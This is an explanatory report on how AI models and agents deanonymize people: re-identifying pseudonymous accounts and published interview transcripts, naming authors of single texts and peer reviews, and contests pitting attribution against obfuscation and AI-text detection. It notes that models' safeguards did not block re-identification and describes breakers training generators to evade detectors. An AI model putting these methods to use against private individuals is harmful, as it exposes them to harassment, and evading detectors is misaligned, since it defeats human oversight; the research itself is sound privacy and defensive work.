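Suppose the system names the right person 45% of the time and a wrong person 5% of the time when the target is in the pool. When the target isn't in the pool, it names someone 0.1% of the time. If every target is in the pool, precision (the share of named matches that are correct) is 90%. It falls to 75% if one target in 100 is in the pool, and to 4% if one in 10,000 is.

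The last case might be an employer that believes one of 10,000 anonymous accounts belongs to a member of its staff. The system would have slightly less than a 50% chance of finding the right account, and it would also wrongly link about ten strangers' accounts to employees.

The employer could demand more confidence before accepting a match. Lermen and colleagues measured how much this would lower recall, using 5,000 extra Reddit users who had no match in the pool. They report that the system would still find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

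This figure is not very reliable. If one target in 10,000 has a match, finding 9% of the matches means 0.09 correct names per 10,000 targets, so 90% precision allows only 0.01 wrong ones, or about one false alarm per million. A test on 5,000 people can't measure a rate that low, because a single false alarm would already be 200 per million. The 9% must therefore come from a threshold at which there were none. But a system with a true rate of 600 per million would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 5,000 tries, and its precision would be about 1.5%. The experiment does show that the most confident matches are very reliable when matches are fairly common, but it doesn't show how well a search for one person in 10,000 would work.

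### Interview transcripts

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about how they use AI at work. It had removed some identifying details. Most of the interviewees had not linked their transcripts to their names, so the collection is closer to a real target than the Hacker News accounts. But nobody outside the project knows which identifications are correct.

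Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to classify the 125 interviews with scientists, and it labeled 24 as discussing published work. A second model with web search looked for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in each match. It gave very high confidence ratings for seven interviews, and Li accepted six of these matches after reading the transcripts and publications. Some of the matches were theses or dissertations, which have a single author. A match to a paper with several authors may only show that the scientist was one of them.

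Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It named 11 people. They judged nine of the matches right and the other two wrong because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. The nine are 27% of these 33 scientists but only 7% of all 125, and most of the others had given less to search for. The models' safeguards did not prevent re-identification in either study.

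Ko and colleagues also independently identified six of the scientists, but they can't tell whether these are the same six as Li's because both studies kept the names secret. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) then searched all 1,250 interviews and kept a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 people, or 3.4%, with a higher rate among scientists than in the other groups. Requiring repeated matches reduces random errors, but a model can make the same mistake three times. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), which tests ways of protecting such interviews, notes that no participant has confirmed an identification.

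Being identified could be awkward for the interviewees, some of whom had criticized colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills. When Li alerted Anthropic, the company replied that participants had consented to the publication of their transcripts and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li notes that the interviewer had told members of the general workforce that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

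Ko and colleagues have one confirmed case. They gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names and email addresses masked, and it named one person by combining hints about workplace, research topic and career dates from different conversations. The conversations came from the researchers' own group, which had at most 12 users, so they could check that the person belonged to it. They also tested search histories that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006. They picked 40 promising histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and the agent produced ten identities that the researchers could support with public records. Because of that selection, the result is weak evidence of how often an agent could identify the average user.

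### Are careful people as easy to find?

Most of the accounts with known owners belonged to people who had made the connection public themselves. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people may never have cared about anonymity and are probably easier to find than average. A reader commenting on their summary of the work made the same objection about the split Reddit accounts. The users whose histories were split had not been trying to hide the link between the two parts, whereas someone who opens a second account to keep a secret would presumably avoid their usual subjects.

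The subjects may also have been easier to identify because the models had learned about some of them in training. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit, though they note that memory alone can't explain why longer reasoning improved the results. Wen and Li tested memory directly, using 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. They had a model write invented interviews from facts on those people's web pages, without their names. The best systems identified 47–48% of the people with web search, and three models with public weights identified between 15% and 28% without it. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that success at naming authors from memory depends on how much of their writing was in the training data. Journalists and filmmakers were the largest groups in Wen and Li's sample, and quietreed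 has a much smaller public record than they do.

Lermen and colleagues reply that the bias should affect recall more than errors. A careful person's posts contain fewer clues, so a well-calibrated system should abstain more often, but they see no reason it would name the wrong person more often. They conclude that their false-positive rates should carry over to real accounts even if their recall doesn't.

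Wen and Li's results by occupation allow a rough check of Lermen and colleagues' prediction. Counting only high-confidence answers and averaging over all the systems tested, the models identified 51% of professors, whose publications and employers are easy to look up, and 6% of actors. These answers were right 90% of the time for professors and 48% of the time for actors, which means about six wrong names per hundred interviews with professors and six or seven per hundred with actors. As predicted, the rate of wrong names hardly changed, although recall was about eight times lower for actors.

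But precision fell by almost half. The same would happen to Lermen and colleagues' system if it were used on people who hide well. Suppose it names the right person 45% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, so its precision is 90%. If careful people brought the first figure down to 5% and the second didn't change, half of the names it gave would be wrong, even if everyone it looked for were in the pool. So the reply is probably correct about error rates, but it doesn't justify expecting 90% precision on careful people.

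It also assumes that a careful person writes less, but Quietreed could lie instead. If she said she lived in Hull, a system might confidently but wrongly name a pharmacist there, and a false-positive rate measured on honest accounts would not reflect such errors.

Being careful may protect people less than they expect, though. In Paleka and colleagues' study, the agent started from the names of consenting volunteers and wrote a dossier on each. One volunteer confirmed that it had uncovered an infidelity they "thought was well hidden". Another had never written publicly about a family connection that the agent found. Identifying the person behind a pseudonym is a different task, but these volunteers had misjudged what could be found about them, and a pseudonymous writer can make the same mistake.

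Someone using such a system on people who are careful to stay anonymous could restore its precision by accepting only the most confident matches. To choose the confidence threshold, they would need a test set of careful people whose identities they already knew. Lermen and colleagues had no such set, so they tested people who had identified themselves.

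## How well can AI name the author of a single text?

Lermen and colleagues' systems start from a person's accumulated posts and look for a match with a search engine or in a pool of candidates. Naming the author of a single text is harder for a model that has no web access, list of names or writing samples. To answer correctly, the model has to draw on what it learned in training.

### From word counts to memory

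Stylometry began with short lists of candidate authors. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace tried to determine whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote each of twelve Federalist Papers, political essays that appeared in New York newspapers in 1787–88 under the name "Publius". Both men had left plenty of signed writing. Their average sentence lengths were nearly identical, at 34.55 words for Hamilton's known papers and 34.59 for Madison's, according to Time's *Madison's Avenue*. So Mosteller and Wallace counted words like "upon", "whilst" and "by", and concluded that Madison had written all twelve.

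Later researchers used much longer lists of candidates. The experiment with 100,000 candidates mentioned earlier comes from *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012). When the program could decline to answer, its precision rose from 20% to over 80%, and its recall fell by half. In *Cracking double-blind review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the text of research papers and the names in their bibliographies. It attributed up to 73% of papers correctly among up to 2,000 authors. All of these methods needed a list of candidates and samples of each candidate's writing.

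A language model's training data includes much of what people have published online, and therefore a great many writing samples. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted unpublished drafts into Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, and asked it to guess the author, and it named her. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reports that the model needed only 125 words of a political column to identify her, even though she had logged out and used a private browser window. Piper wrote in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the model also recognized her from text she had written in high school and from genres she had never published in.

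A blogger repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are*. Opus 4.7 named the blogger from their own posts, including one that was cut short. It also named a second writer from the opening of an essay, but failed when the excerpt was much shorter.

These stories are hard to generalize from. People are more likely to write about a model that recognized them than about one that didn't. The blog posts were also online already, so the model may have seen them in training with the author's name attached. Researchers call this contamination, and a study that does not rule it out may measure how well a model remembers a text instead of how well it recognizes a writer.

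### Texts the models could not have memorized

Desai and colleagues collected 18,677 texts, chosen to avoid contamination. Most were anonymous peer reviews of submissions to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading AI conference. The study used 15,136 of these reviews by 3,342 reviewers, whose identities the conference never published. Hal Daumé III, a member of the team and a former program co-chair of the conference, had approval from a research ethics board to analyze the reviews. He ran that part of the study alone and shared only overall results with his colleagues. Six researchers, four of them on the team, also contributed 398 anonymous reviews that they had written themselves.

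The other texts were public: reviews that journals had published with the reviewer's name, research papers on natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle language), short stories, and Reddit comments of at least 200 words. All appeared after September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release date is a safer limit than a company's stated cutoff date for training data, which usually covers only the first and largest phase of training.

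Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in the study, came out about ten days after the team finished collecting the public texts. By the strict rule, only Opus 5.5 is certain not to have seen them, though Fable's stated cutoff is June 2026. Opus 5.5 still named the account behind 17% of the Reddit comments. Fable also did better on the private reviews than on the stories and Reddit comments, the opposite of what one would expect if it were recalling texts.

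The researchers removed names, affiliations, web links and other identifying details from the texts before the test. But in an early run, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text the account holder had written. The team therefore queried nearly all the models through a direct connection that carried no account details.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 named the author | Without texts that a detector labeled AI-written |
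| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | not reported |
| Reviews contributed by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| NLP papers (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 34.6% |
| Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31.1% | 31.8% |

Fable 5.2 named the right person 78% of the time on the journal reviews that came from the *Nature* family, which tends to choose prominent experts as reviewers.

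The 55.5% allows for small differences in how a name is written, such as an initial in place of a first name, and falls to 50.2% with exact matching. Both figures are shares of reviews, not reviewers, and one easily recognized person may have written several reviews. Similarly, on Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the author for 31% of comments but named only 26% of the 860 users at least once, because the most active users were easier to name and wrote more comments.

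Naming a Reddit user means giving the username, which anyone who saw the comment on the site would already know. The result matters because the same ability could link a comment from a user's secret second account to their main one. If someone has posted hundreds of times as quietreed, a model might recognize her writing in a comment she posts as oldbellows. The study did not test this directly, since every comment came from the account the model had to name.

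### When to believe the name

Each model also stated its confidence in its answers. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. That is about 22 correct names and three wrong ones for every 100 texts. Accepting every answer would have raised the number of correct names only to 27 and added about 70 wrong ones. A user who ignores the low-confidence answers therefore avoids nearly all the mistakes but loses a fifth of the correct names. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of its answers.

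These figures exclude the ICML reviews, and the 25% threshold does not carry over to other companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were right only a little over half the time when they stated at least 25% confidence.

Like any precision figure, the 87% also depends on the mix of texts. If nine in ten came from people the model knows nothing about, and it still gave three wrong names above the threshold per 100 texts, precision would fall to about 42%.

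Another way to filter answers is to ask the same question several times. Fable 5.2 judged each Reddit comment five times and gave the same answer every time for 404 of them. That answer was right for 310 of the 404, or 77%. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but it doesn't catch mistakes the model makes consistently, as it did on the other 94 comments.

Forgery is another reason for caution, because someone could imitate a person's style to make a model name them as the author of a text they never wrote. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write Reddit comments in the style of 565 real accounts, giving it only the username and the forum. They then asked the same model who wrote the comments. For accounts it knew well and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the target 45% of the time. Nobody has yet shown that such imitations would fool people who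 know the target's writing.

### What makes a person recognizable

The best predictor of success is how much text by or about a person was probably in the model's training data. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the leading models, so Desai and colleagues used proxies. For Reddit users, they counted posts and comments in the same forum between June 2025 and May 2026.

| Posts and comments in the forum over the year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 named the user |
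| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47 | 2.1% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% |

The same pattern appears in fiction. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of stories by people with no profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, and of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there. Results also varied by forum, with Fable 5.2 naming the author of 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. The researchers suggest that AI companies may favor programming discussions when choosing training data, because these make models better at writing code.

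A simpler proxy worked better. The team gave a model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3. For the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in none of the cases where it had rated that person 0 and in 76% of the cases where it had rated them 3. On Reddit, in a random pairing of an account that Opus 5.5 identified with an account that it didn't, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating 89% of the time and more posts 78% of the time.

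One model's rating also predicts another model's success, which suggests that the ratings depend more on what is on the web than on any one company's choices. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) found a related pattern in three older models, which reproduced the co-author lists of highly cited researchers more accurately than those of less cited researchers. The gap disappeared in clinical medicine and nearly disappeared for researchers in North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa.

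If someone checks their own risk by asking a model to rate how recognizable they are, a high rating is a good reason to worry, but a low one is weaker reassurance. More than half of the Reddit comments that Gemini 4 Argon attributed correctly came from accounts it had rated below 1.5.

Longer texts are also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. Among the reviews that the six researchers contributed, it named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews and 31% of meta-reviews, which are shorter summaries of other people's reviews. Only two of the six wrote meta-reviews, so part of that gap may come from which researchers wrote them.

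Some reviewers reveal who they are by citing their own papers. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the published reviews with such a citation, compared with 17% of the others. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained one, so most of its correct answers came from reviews without one.

### Who stays hidden

People who have published little under any name are still hard to identify from a single text. Fable 5.2 identified the author of one of the 47 comments by Reddit users with no other recent activity in the forum. Quietreed has published almost nothing under her own name. A model may have learned a lot about her account and still be unable to name its owner, because nobody has published her real name alongside the account's.

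That protects her only until someone combines the two methods, which could work even if she isn't famous. A model could link an unsigned post to quietreed from memory. An agent with a search engine, like the one Lermen and colleagues tested, could then read quietreed's posts and look for a hospital pharmacist in Leeds.

Piper is in the opposite position. She has published so much that an AI model can probably recognize almost anything she writes, even on a subject she has never written about publicly. In the earlier offense–defense model, quietreed could try to delete her old posts before anyone copied them, but deleting posts doesn't remove what an AI model has already learned from them. The line between the two groups also moves. Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning let models name some people they had learned only a little about.

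### Topic or style?

A model might identify an author only because it knows who works on the subject. To test this, the researchers took 34 NLP papers that appeared after Opus 5.5's training cutoff and that a detector labeled human-written. They gave the model either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher who worked on the problem. In a third condition, they gave it the full text and asked who wrote the paper.

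| What Opus 5.5 received | Named at least one author |
| --- | --- |
| Five topic keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text | 76% |

The keywords were enough for only four of the 34 papers, so knowing the field explains little. It is harder to say how much of the rest is due to style, because an abstract contains both the authors' own wording and a precise account of their idea. The full text adds more of their prose, but also datasets, methods and citations of earlier work, some of it their own. The question also changed between conditions, and the difference between abstract and full text rests on eight papers.

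A second test separates the two better because it used reviews. The reviewer did not write the paper under review, so its title and abstract reveal nothing about how the reviewer writes. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time when given only the title and abstract, and 28% of the time when given the review itself. The identifying information was therefore in the reviews, although it could be the reviewers' opinions and expertise as much as their phrasing. When Fable 5.2 named an ICML reviewer correctly, its explanation was more likely to mention technical reasoning or earlier research. Explanations that focused on the review's format tended to accompany wrong answers. Style also seems to matter, since having an AI paraphrase a text while keeping its content lowered accuracy but did not remove the risk.

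### Blind peer review

Many journals and conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Hiding the authors is meant to stop reviewers from favoring famous names and institutions, and hiding the reviewers lets them criticize a paper without fear of retaliation. AI threatens the two kinds of anonymity to different degrees.

Bauersfeld and colleagues note that experienced researchers can often guess which group a submission comes from, so authors' anonymity was already weak. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, the title and abstract of a paper, along with the names of five researchers. One was an author of the paper, and the other four worked on similar topics. The model ranked the real author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.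 When the other four came from unrelated fields, it did so 69% of the time.

Gloire and Mitra stress a comparison with twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each and picked the right author only 11% of the time. That is well below chance, and the graduate researchers also did worse than chance when their top two, three or four choices were counted. Something about the task must have misled them. Perhaps they chose the names they had heard of. The model was about twice as accurate as guessing, which is a better measure of its ability than its fourfold lead over the graduate researchers.

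The study also found that the model did about equally well with senior and junior authors. This is weak evidence against the importance of exposure, because the test left little room for a difference to appear. At one confidence level, the model narrowed the five names to about two, which included the real author 54% of the time for senior researchers and 52% for junior ones. Two names picked at random would include the author 40% of the time. Gloire and Mitra also measured seniority by number of publications, which Desai and colleagues found barely predicts which ICML reviewers Fable 5.2 can name. Familiarity with the particular person predicts this far better.

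Their check for contamination was also looser. They used papers from January 2024 onward because the model's documented training data ended in 2023, but its developer released it in September 2024. In early trials they let the models name authors freely, and the answers were too erratic to analyze. Later models have become good at naming an author without a list of candidates.

Reviewers have more to lose, because authors previously had little besides guesswork and the occasional self-citation to identify them. Authors also have a convenient pool of candidates. ICML published a list of its 2020 reviewers, and giving Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on it raised accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score with the list was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off it, so Fable 5.2 correctly attributed about nine in ten of the reviews whose writers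 were listed. An author who asked the model about three reviews would get more than two correct names on average.

It is unknown whether this changes how people review. Gloire and Mitra point out that the remaining uncertainty may be enough to keep the system working. A reviewer whom a model names can still deny writing the review, and the author has no way to check. But denial will not help much if the author already suspected the same person.

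When people agreed to review for ICML in 2020, no available tool could have named them from a single review. Many have since published more papers, posts and code, which gave later models more to learn from. Some who were obscure students in 2020 may now be easy to recognize from the reviews they wrote then.

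## What happened when attribution and obfuscation systems competed?

Most of the identification results so far come from texts whose writers had not tried to disguise their style. In a few organized contests, some teams enter programs that hide who wrote or said something, others enter programs that try to find out, and the organizers score them against each other. For text, the longest public record comes from PAN, a series of text forensics contests in which teams submit software and the organizers run it.

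### Obfuscators against 44 verifiers

PAN held a contest for obfuscators every year from 2016 to 2018. The organizers tested the obfuscators against 44 authorship verifiers, which were the ones they could still run from those that other teams had entered in PAN's 2013 to 2015 contests. Each obfuscator received pairs of texts by the same author and rewrote one text in each pair. The organizers then counted how often this changed a verifier's output from "same author" to "different authors".

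Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues (2018) set three standards for an obfuscator in *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*. Its texts should be safe (nobody can attribute them to the original author), sound (they paraphrase the original faithfully) and sensible (they are well formed and inconspicuous). Safety alone is not enough, because a program could achieve it by replacing every text with an unrelated one.

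Three teams entered in 2016. The best obfuscator's rewriting eliminated about 47% of a verifier's correct "same author" answers, averaged over all the verifiers. This average gave weak and strong verifiers equal weight, so reducing the number of pairs a verifier recognized from 60 out of 100 to 30 counted as a 50% success, as did reducing it from two to one.

In 2018 the organizers replaced this measure with a points system. An obfuscator earns points each time its rewriting turns a verifier's correct answer into a wrong one, and loses points when it does the reverse. It earns more if the verifier is accurate and if most verifiers had recognized the pair before the rewriting. Verifiers that tend to make the same mistakes share their weight, so a near-copy of an existing verifier adds little. A perfect obfuscator would have scored 1,093 points. The best of the seven obfuscators entered over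 the three years, submitted by Castro and colleagues in 2017, earned about 43% of that. The seven finished in the same order under both measures.

One human assessor judged the other two standards by reading three rewritten texts from each program. The assessor graded their readability on a school scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (fail), then compared them with the originals.

| Obfuscator | Year | Readability grade | Was the meaning preserved? |
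| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mansoorizadeh and colleagues | 2016 | 2 | Correct or passable |
| Mihaylova and colleagues | 2016 | 4 | Incorrect |
| Keswani and colleagues | 2016 | 5 | Incorrect |
| Castro and colleagues | 2017 | 2–3 | Incorrect |
| Bakhteev and Khazov | 2017 | 4 | Incorrect |
| Kocher and Savoy | 2018 | 1–2 | Passable |
| Rahgouy and colleagues | 2018 | 3 | Passable |

Three texts per program is a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect. Kocher and Savoy's program applied 20 rules, such as expanding "'ll" to "will" and swapping "in fact" for "actually". It got the best grade for readability and was the least safe of the seven, because it changed so little. Castro and colleagues' program was the safest, and its texts read tolerably well, but it changed their meaning. If quietreed used it, they might get past a verifier but receive advice about the wrong instrument.

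Part of the difficulty was that obfuscation programs of the time took little account of context. They substituted words from dictionaries, split and joined sentences, or translated a text into another language and back. Rahgouy and colleagues' program sometimes reversed the meaning of a passage.

In other respects the contest favored the obfuscators. The verifiers were several years old, and their designers had assumed that nobody would tamper with the texts. The obfuscators' designers knew some of the verifiers they would face, because the rules in PAN's *Author Masking 2017* named four of them, including the best one from 2015, and linked to their code. Potthast and colleagues distinguish this ordinary identification from a de-obfuscation attack, in which the identifying side tries to reverse or see past the rewriting. None of the 44 verifiers attempted such an attack, yet the best obfuscator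 earned less than half of the available points.

### What the verifiers had learned

The verifiers also had a weakness. Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation in the Evaluation of Authorship Verification*, built a deliberately simple verifier called BAFF, for "Basic and Fairly Flawed". It broke each text into overlapping runs of three characters, computed seven standard measures of how much two texts differed, and passed them to an off-the-shelf classifier. BAFF matched the best programs that teams had submitted in 2014 and 2015. On the 2015 test it was right 76.8% of the time, against 75.7% for the winner, but it did badly on other texts.

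They traced this to six flaws in the tests and in how programs used them, including one in the data. The hundreds of pairs in the 2015 test came from only 15 stage plays by six authors, so two extracts by the same author could share character names. Some texts also contained quirks left by whoever had typed or converted them, such as unusual quotation marks or a four-dot ellipsis, and a program could mistake these for an author's habits.

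Another flaw was that a verifier could look at all the test pairs together. BAFF's most useful measure gave extra weight to character sequences that were rare in the test collection. When the researchers calculated rarity from an unrelated collection of American English, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 59.8%. A forensic expert usually has a single case and no such collection.

Bevendorff and colleagues then assembled 274 cleaner pairs from old adventure and science fiction novels, using each author only once within a genre and period. The rarity-weighted measure alone was right 74% of the time on the 2015 data and 57% on the new pairs. Without that measure, BAFF still reached about 70% on the new pairs, so they did contain some real stylistic signal.

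This makes PAN's obfuscation scores harder to interpret. The 44 verifiers came from contests with these flaws, and some had probably learned to recognize shared names or odd punctuation. An obfuscator that changed the punctuation could fool such a verifier while leaving the author's style recognizable to a better one. The points system gives weak verifiers less weight, but it measures each verifier's strength on the same flawed collections.

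### HIATUS

A much larger contest began in late 2022 with HIATUS (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure), the IARPA program for both attribution and privacy mentioned earlier. Charles River Analytics, Leidos, Raytheon BBN, SRI International, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California lead the six competing teams. Two national laboratories and a University of Maryland research center test their systems. IARPA planned one phase of 21 months and two of 12, so the program would have ended around the summer of 2026.

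IARPA regards attribution and privacy as one problem because both depend on knowing which habits stay constant when a person writes about different things for different readers. An attribution system looks for those habits in other texts, and a privacy system replaces them. A team that discovers someone always puts the reason before the request can use the discovery for either purpose. In IARPA's *HIATUS* (2022), the program manager, Timothy McKinnon, says that competition between the two technologies is meant "to quickly drive development on both sides". Systems must also show non-expert users which features link a text to an author or which changes protect the author.

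The rules fix several of the problems in PAN's contests. Teams submit their systems to the testers, who run them against rivals' systems on texts no team has seen. Attribution systems have to find texts by the same author in large collections, and privacy systems have to stop them.

The testers also commissioned texts to add to those they found online. The Maryland center recruited people to write several pieces each in set genres, including board game reviews, do-it-yourself instructions, obituaries and posts on pet forums (IARPA, 2025). *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025), which uses some of this data, explains that texts by one author in several genres are hard to find on the web. Such texts matter because a program has few shared topics to match when the same person writes a board game review and an obituary.

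The center converted curly quotation marks to straight ones and collapsed irregular spacing, which removes some of the accidental clues that Bevendorff and colleagues had found. From the second phase on, participants wrote in a program that recorded their typing, with their consent, so that the center could discard texts they had probably pasted from a chatbot. English texts had to be at least 340 words long in the first phase, but only 20 to 100 in the third. Russian joined English in the second phase, and Chinese and Arabic in the third, although the center had not yet collected the commissioned Arabic texts by December 2025.

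IARPA has not published the scores from the head-to-head tests. The public evidence consists of papers in which teams tested their own systems on the portion of the data that IARPA released for development. One of these papers, *Improving Authorship Privacy* (Kandula, Karakos and colleagues, 2024), describes an obfuscation system from Raytheon BBN that rewrites an author's texts in four ways and keeps the version with the best combined score for privacy, meaning and fluency.

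They report privacy as an equal error rate, a measure that also matters for the voice contests below. An attribution system gives each pair of texts a similarity score and declares a match when the score exceeds a threshold that its operator sets. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more real ones. The equal error rate is the rate of each error at the threshold where the two rates are the same. It is zero for a perfect system and 50% for one that guesses, so a higher rate means more privacy.

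| Version of the texts | Equal error rate | Similarity of meaning to the original (1 = identical) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.4% | 1.00 |
| Rewritten by a translation model | 8.2% | 0.68 |
| Rewritten in the style of another domain | 8.9% | 0.63 |
| Rewritten once by Llama-2 7B | 17.4% | 0.65 |
| Rewritten twice by Llama-2 7B | 18.6% | 0.77 |
| Best version chosen for each author | 20.6% | 0.77 |

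Protection improved about sixfold by this measure, using a small open-weight model from 2023 that the team had compressed to run quickly on one graphics card. The last column, which scores how much of the meaning was preserved, is a rough guide at best. Two rewritings oddly score higher than one, and Kandula and colleagues warn that a high score does not guarantee that the facts are unchanged.

They also acknowledge that their privacy scores are only as good as the attribution system used to compute them. Their program chooses among the four versions by measuring how far each has moved from the original according to LUAR, a published attribution model. They then report that same distance as one of two indicators of privacy. LUAR was not adjusted in response to the rewriting, so this tests the rewriting against a fixed attribution system, which HIATUS's own contest is supposed to improve on.

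Government agencies have obtained HIATUS systems without waiting for public results. According to GSA's *Experiments*, a US General Services Administration page, the program's attribution and privacy systems are free to federal agencies and their contractors, and several agencies have already received some of them. Attribution research under the program continued into its final year, with papers such as *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026).

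### When the attackers got a contest of their own

The clearest public comparison between a fixed opponent and a better-prepared one concerns voice anonymization software, which makes a recording sound like somebody else while preserving what the speaker said. A call center might use it before sending recordings to an outside company for analysis. The VoicePrivacy Challenge has tested such software since 2020.

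*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2024 contest, in which 13 teams entered 36 systems. Each system had to disguise every recording separately while preserving the words and the speaker's emotion. A speech recognizer measured how many words were still recognizable, and another program did the same for emotions such as anger. Teams aimed for one or more of four privacy levels, set at equal error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the organizers ranked the systems at each level by how well they preserved words and emotion.

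The attacker in this contest had more information than PAN's verifiers. It had several recordings of each person it was looking for and a copy of the anonymization software, which it ran on those recordings so that it could compare disguised speech with disguised speech. It also learned to recognize speakers from about 104,000 other recordings anonymized the same way.

The same idea works for text. Suppose quietreed runs everything she posts as oldbellows through a rewriting program. An investigator who compares the rewritten posts with quietreed's ordinary ones may see little resemblance. But if the investigator runs quietreed's posts through the same program, both sets will have the same distortions, and any writing habits that survived will be easier to notice. If the investigator also runs thousands of strangers' posts through the program, a model could learn which habits usually survive.

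This informed attacker was still a standard one, which the organizers had designed and every team used. In a follow-up contest, the organizers invited teams to build better attackers. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, chose seven anonymization systems, four entered in the 2024 contest and three supplied by the organizers as baselines. Eleven teams submitted 55 sets of results. The teams were given anonymized recordings to train on, descriptions of all seven systems and the code for some of them.

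The best attackers lowered the equal error rate by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the system, a relative reduction of 25–44%. The organizers concluded that the 2024 contest had overestimated the protection of the best systems, but found that they still offered moderate protection, with equal error rates above 25%.

The winning method against six of the seven systems was fairly ordinary. A team took a speaker recognition model pretrained on a lot of speech and fine-tuned it on the anonymized recordings. Much of the weakness in the original test therefore came from the organizers' choice of a modest attacker.

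An error rate of 25% can mean good or poor protection, depending on what the attacker knows. The test contained 997 pairs of recordings by the same speaker and 20,653 by different speakers. At an equal error rate of 25%, an attacker would accept about 748 of the same-speaker pairs and 5,163 of the different-speaker pairs, so only 13% of the accepted pairs would be correct matches. At 40%, only 7% would be correct. At either error rate, the system would be of little use for picking one speaker out of a crowd.

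But suppose the attacker already has a suspect and knows that nine recordings come from one person, such as sentences from the same phone call. If mistakes on different sentences were independent, a majority vote over the nine would be right about 73% of the time at an error rate of 40%, and 95% at an error rate of 25%. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a distinctive speaker is probably distinctive in every sentence. Still, the difference between the two error rates could be enough to turn a weak suspicion into a strong one.

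The 2024 results show the same problem on a smaller scale. One entry at the highest privacy level, above 40%, had not anonymized the attacker's training data as the rules required. Tomashenko and colleagues note that this may have weakened the attacker and made the system look more private than it was.

### Generators against detectors

PAN's contest for obfuscators ended in 2018, and its authorship verification tasks later gave way to Voight-Kampff, a contest in which detectors decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Detectors don't have to identify individual authors, but the contest is relevant here because both sides can enter. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes it as a "builder–breaker" contest. Teams at PAN build detectors, and teams at a partner event called ELOQUENT submit disguised AI texts meant to defeat them.

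The contest has run every year since 2024. In 2025 it had two parts, one for telling human from AI text and one for judging how much an AI had contributed to a text that a person also worked on. Bevendorff et al. (2025), in *Overview of the 'Voight-Kampff' Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, report that 21 detectors entered the second part. The best scored 0.65 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.48 for the organizers' best baseline. Some of the texts were written by a machine and edited by a person, and others mixed human and machine writing throughout, so the modest score reflects a harder task than spotting pure AI writing.

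In 2026 the task was again to tell whether a human or an AI wrote a text. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* explains that the organizers had instructed the AI models to change their style. Detectors still performed well. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, reports placing second with a mean score of 0.974 out of 1 and attributes the result to careful selection of training data.

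Some breakers also succeeded. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026) reports that changes in the structure of AI writing got past state-of-the-art detectors. Another team, on the program of PAN's *Shared Tasks*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to evade detection. These results are compatible with Thorat's, because developers can prepare a detector for the disguise that comes from telling a model to write in a different style, while a generator trained against detectors can learn to exploit their weaknesses.

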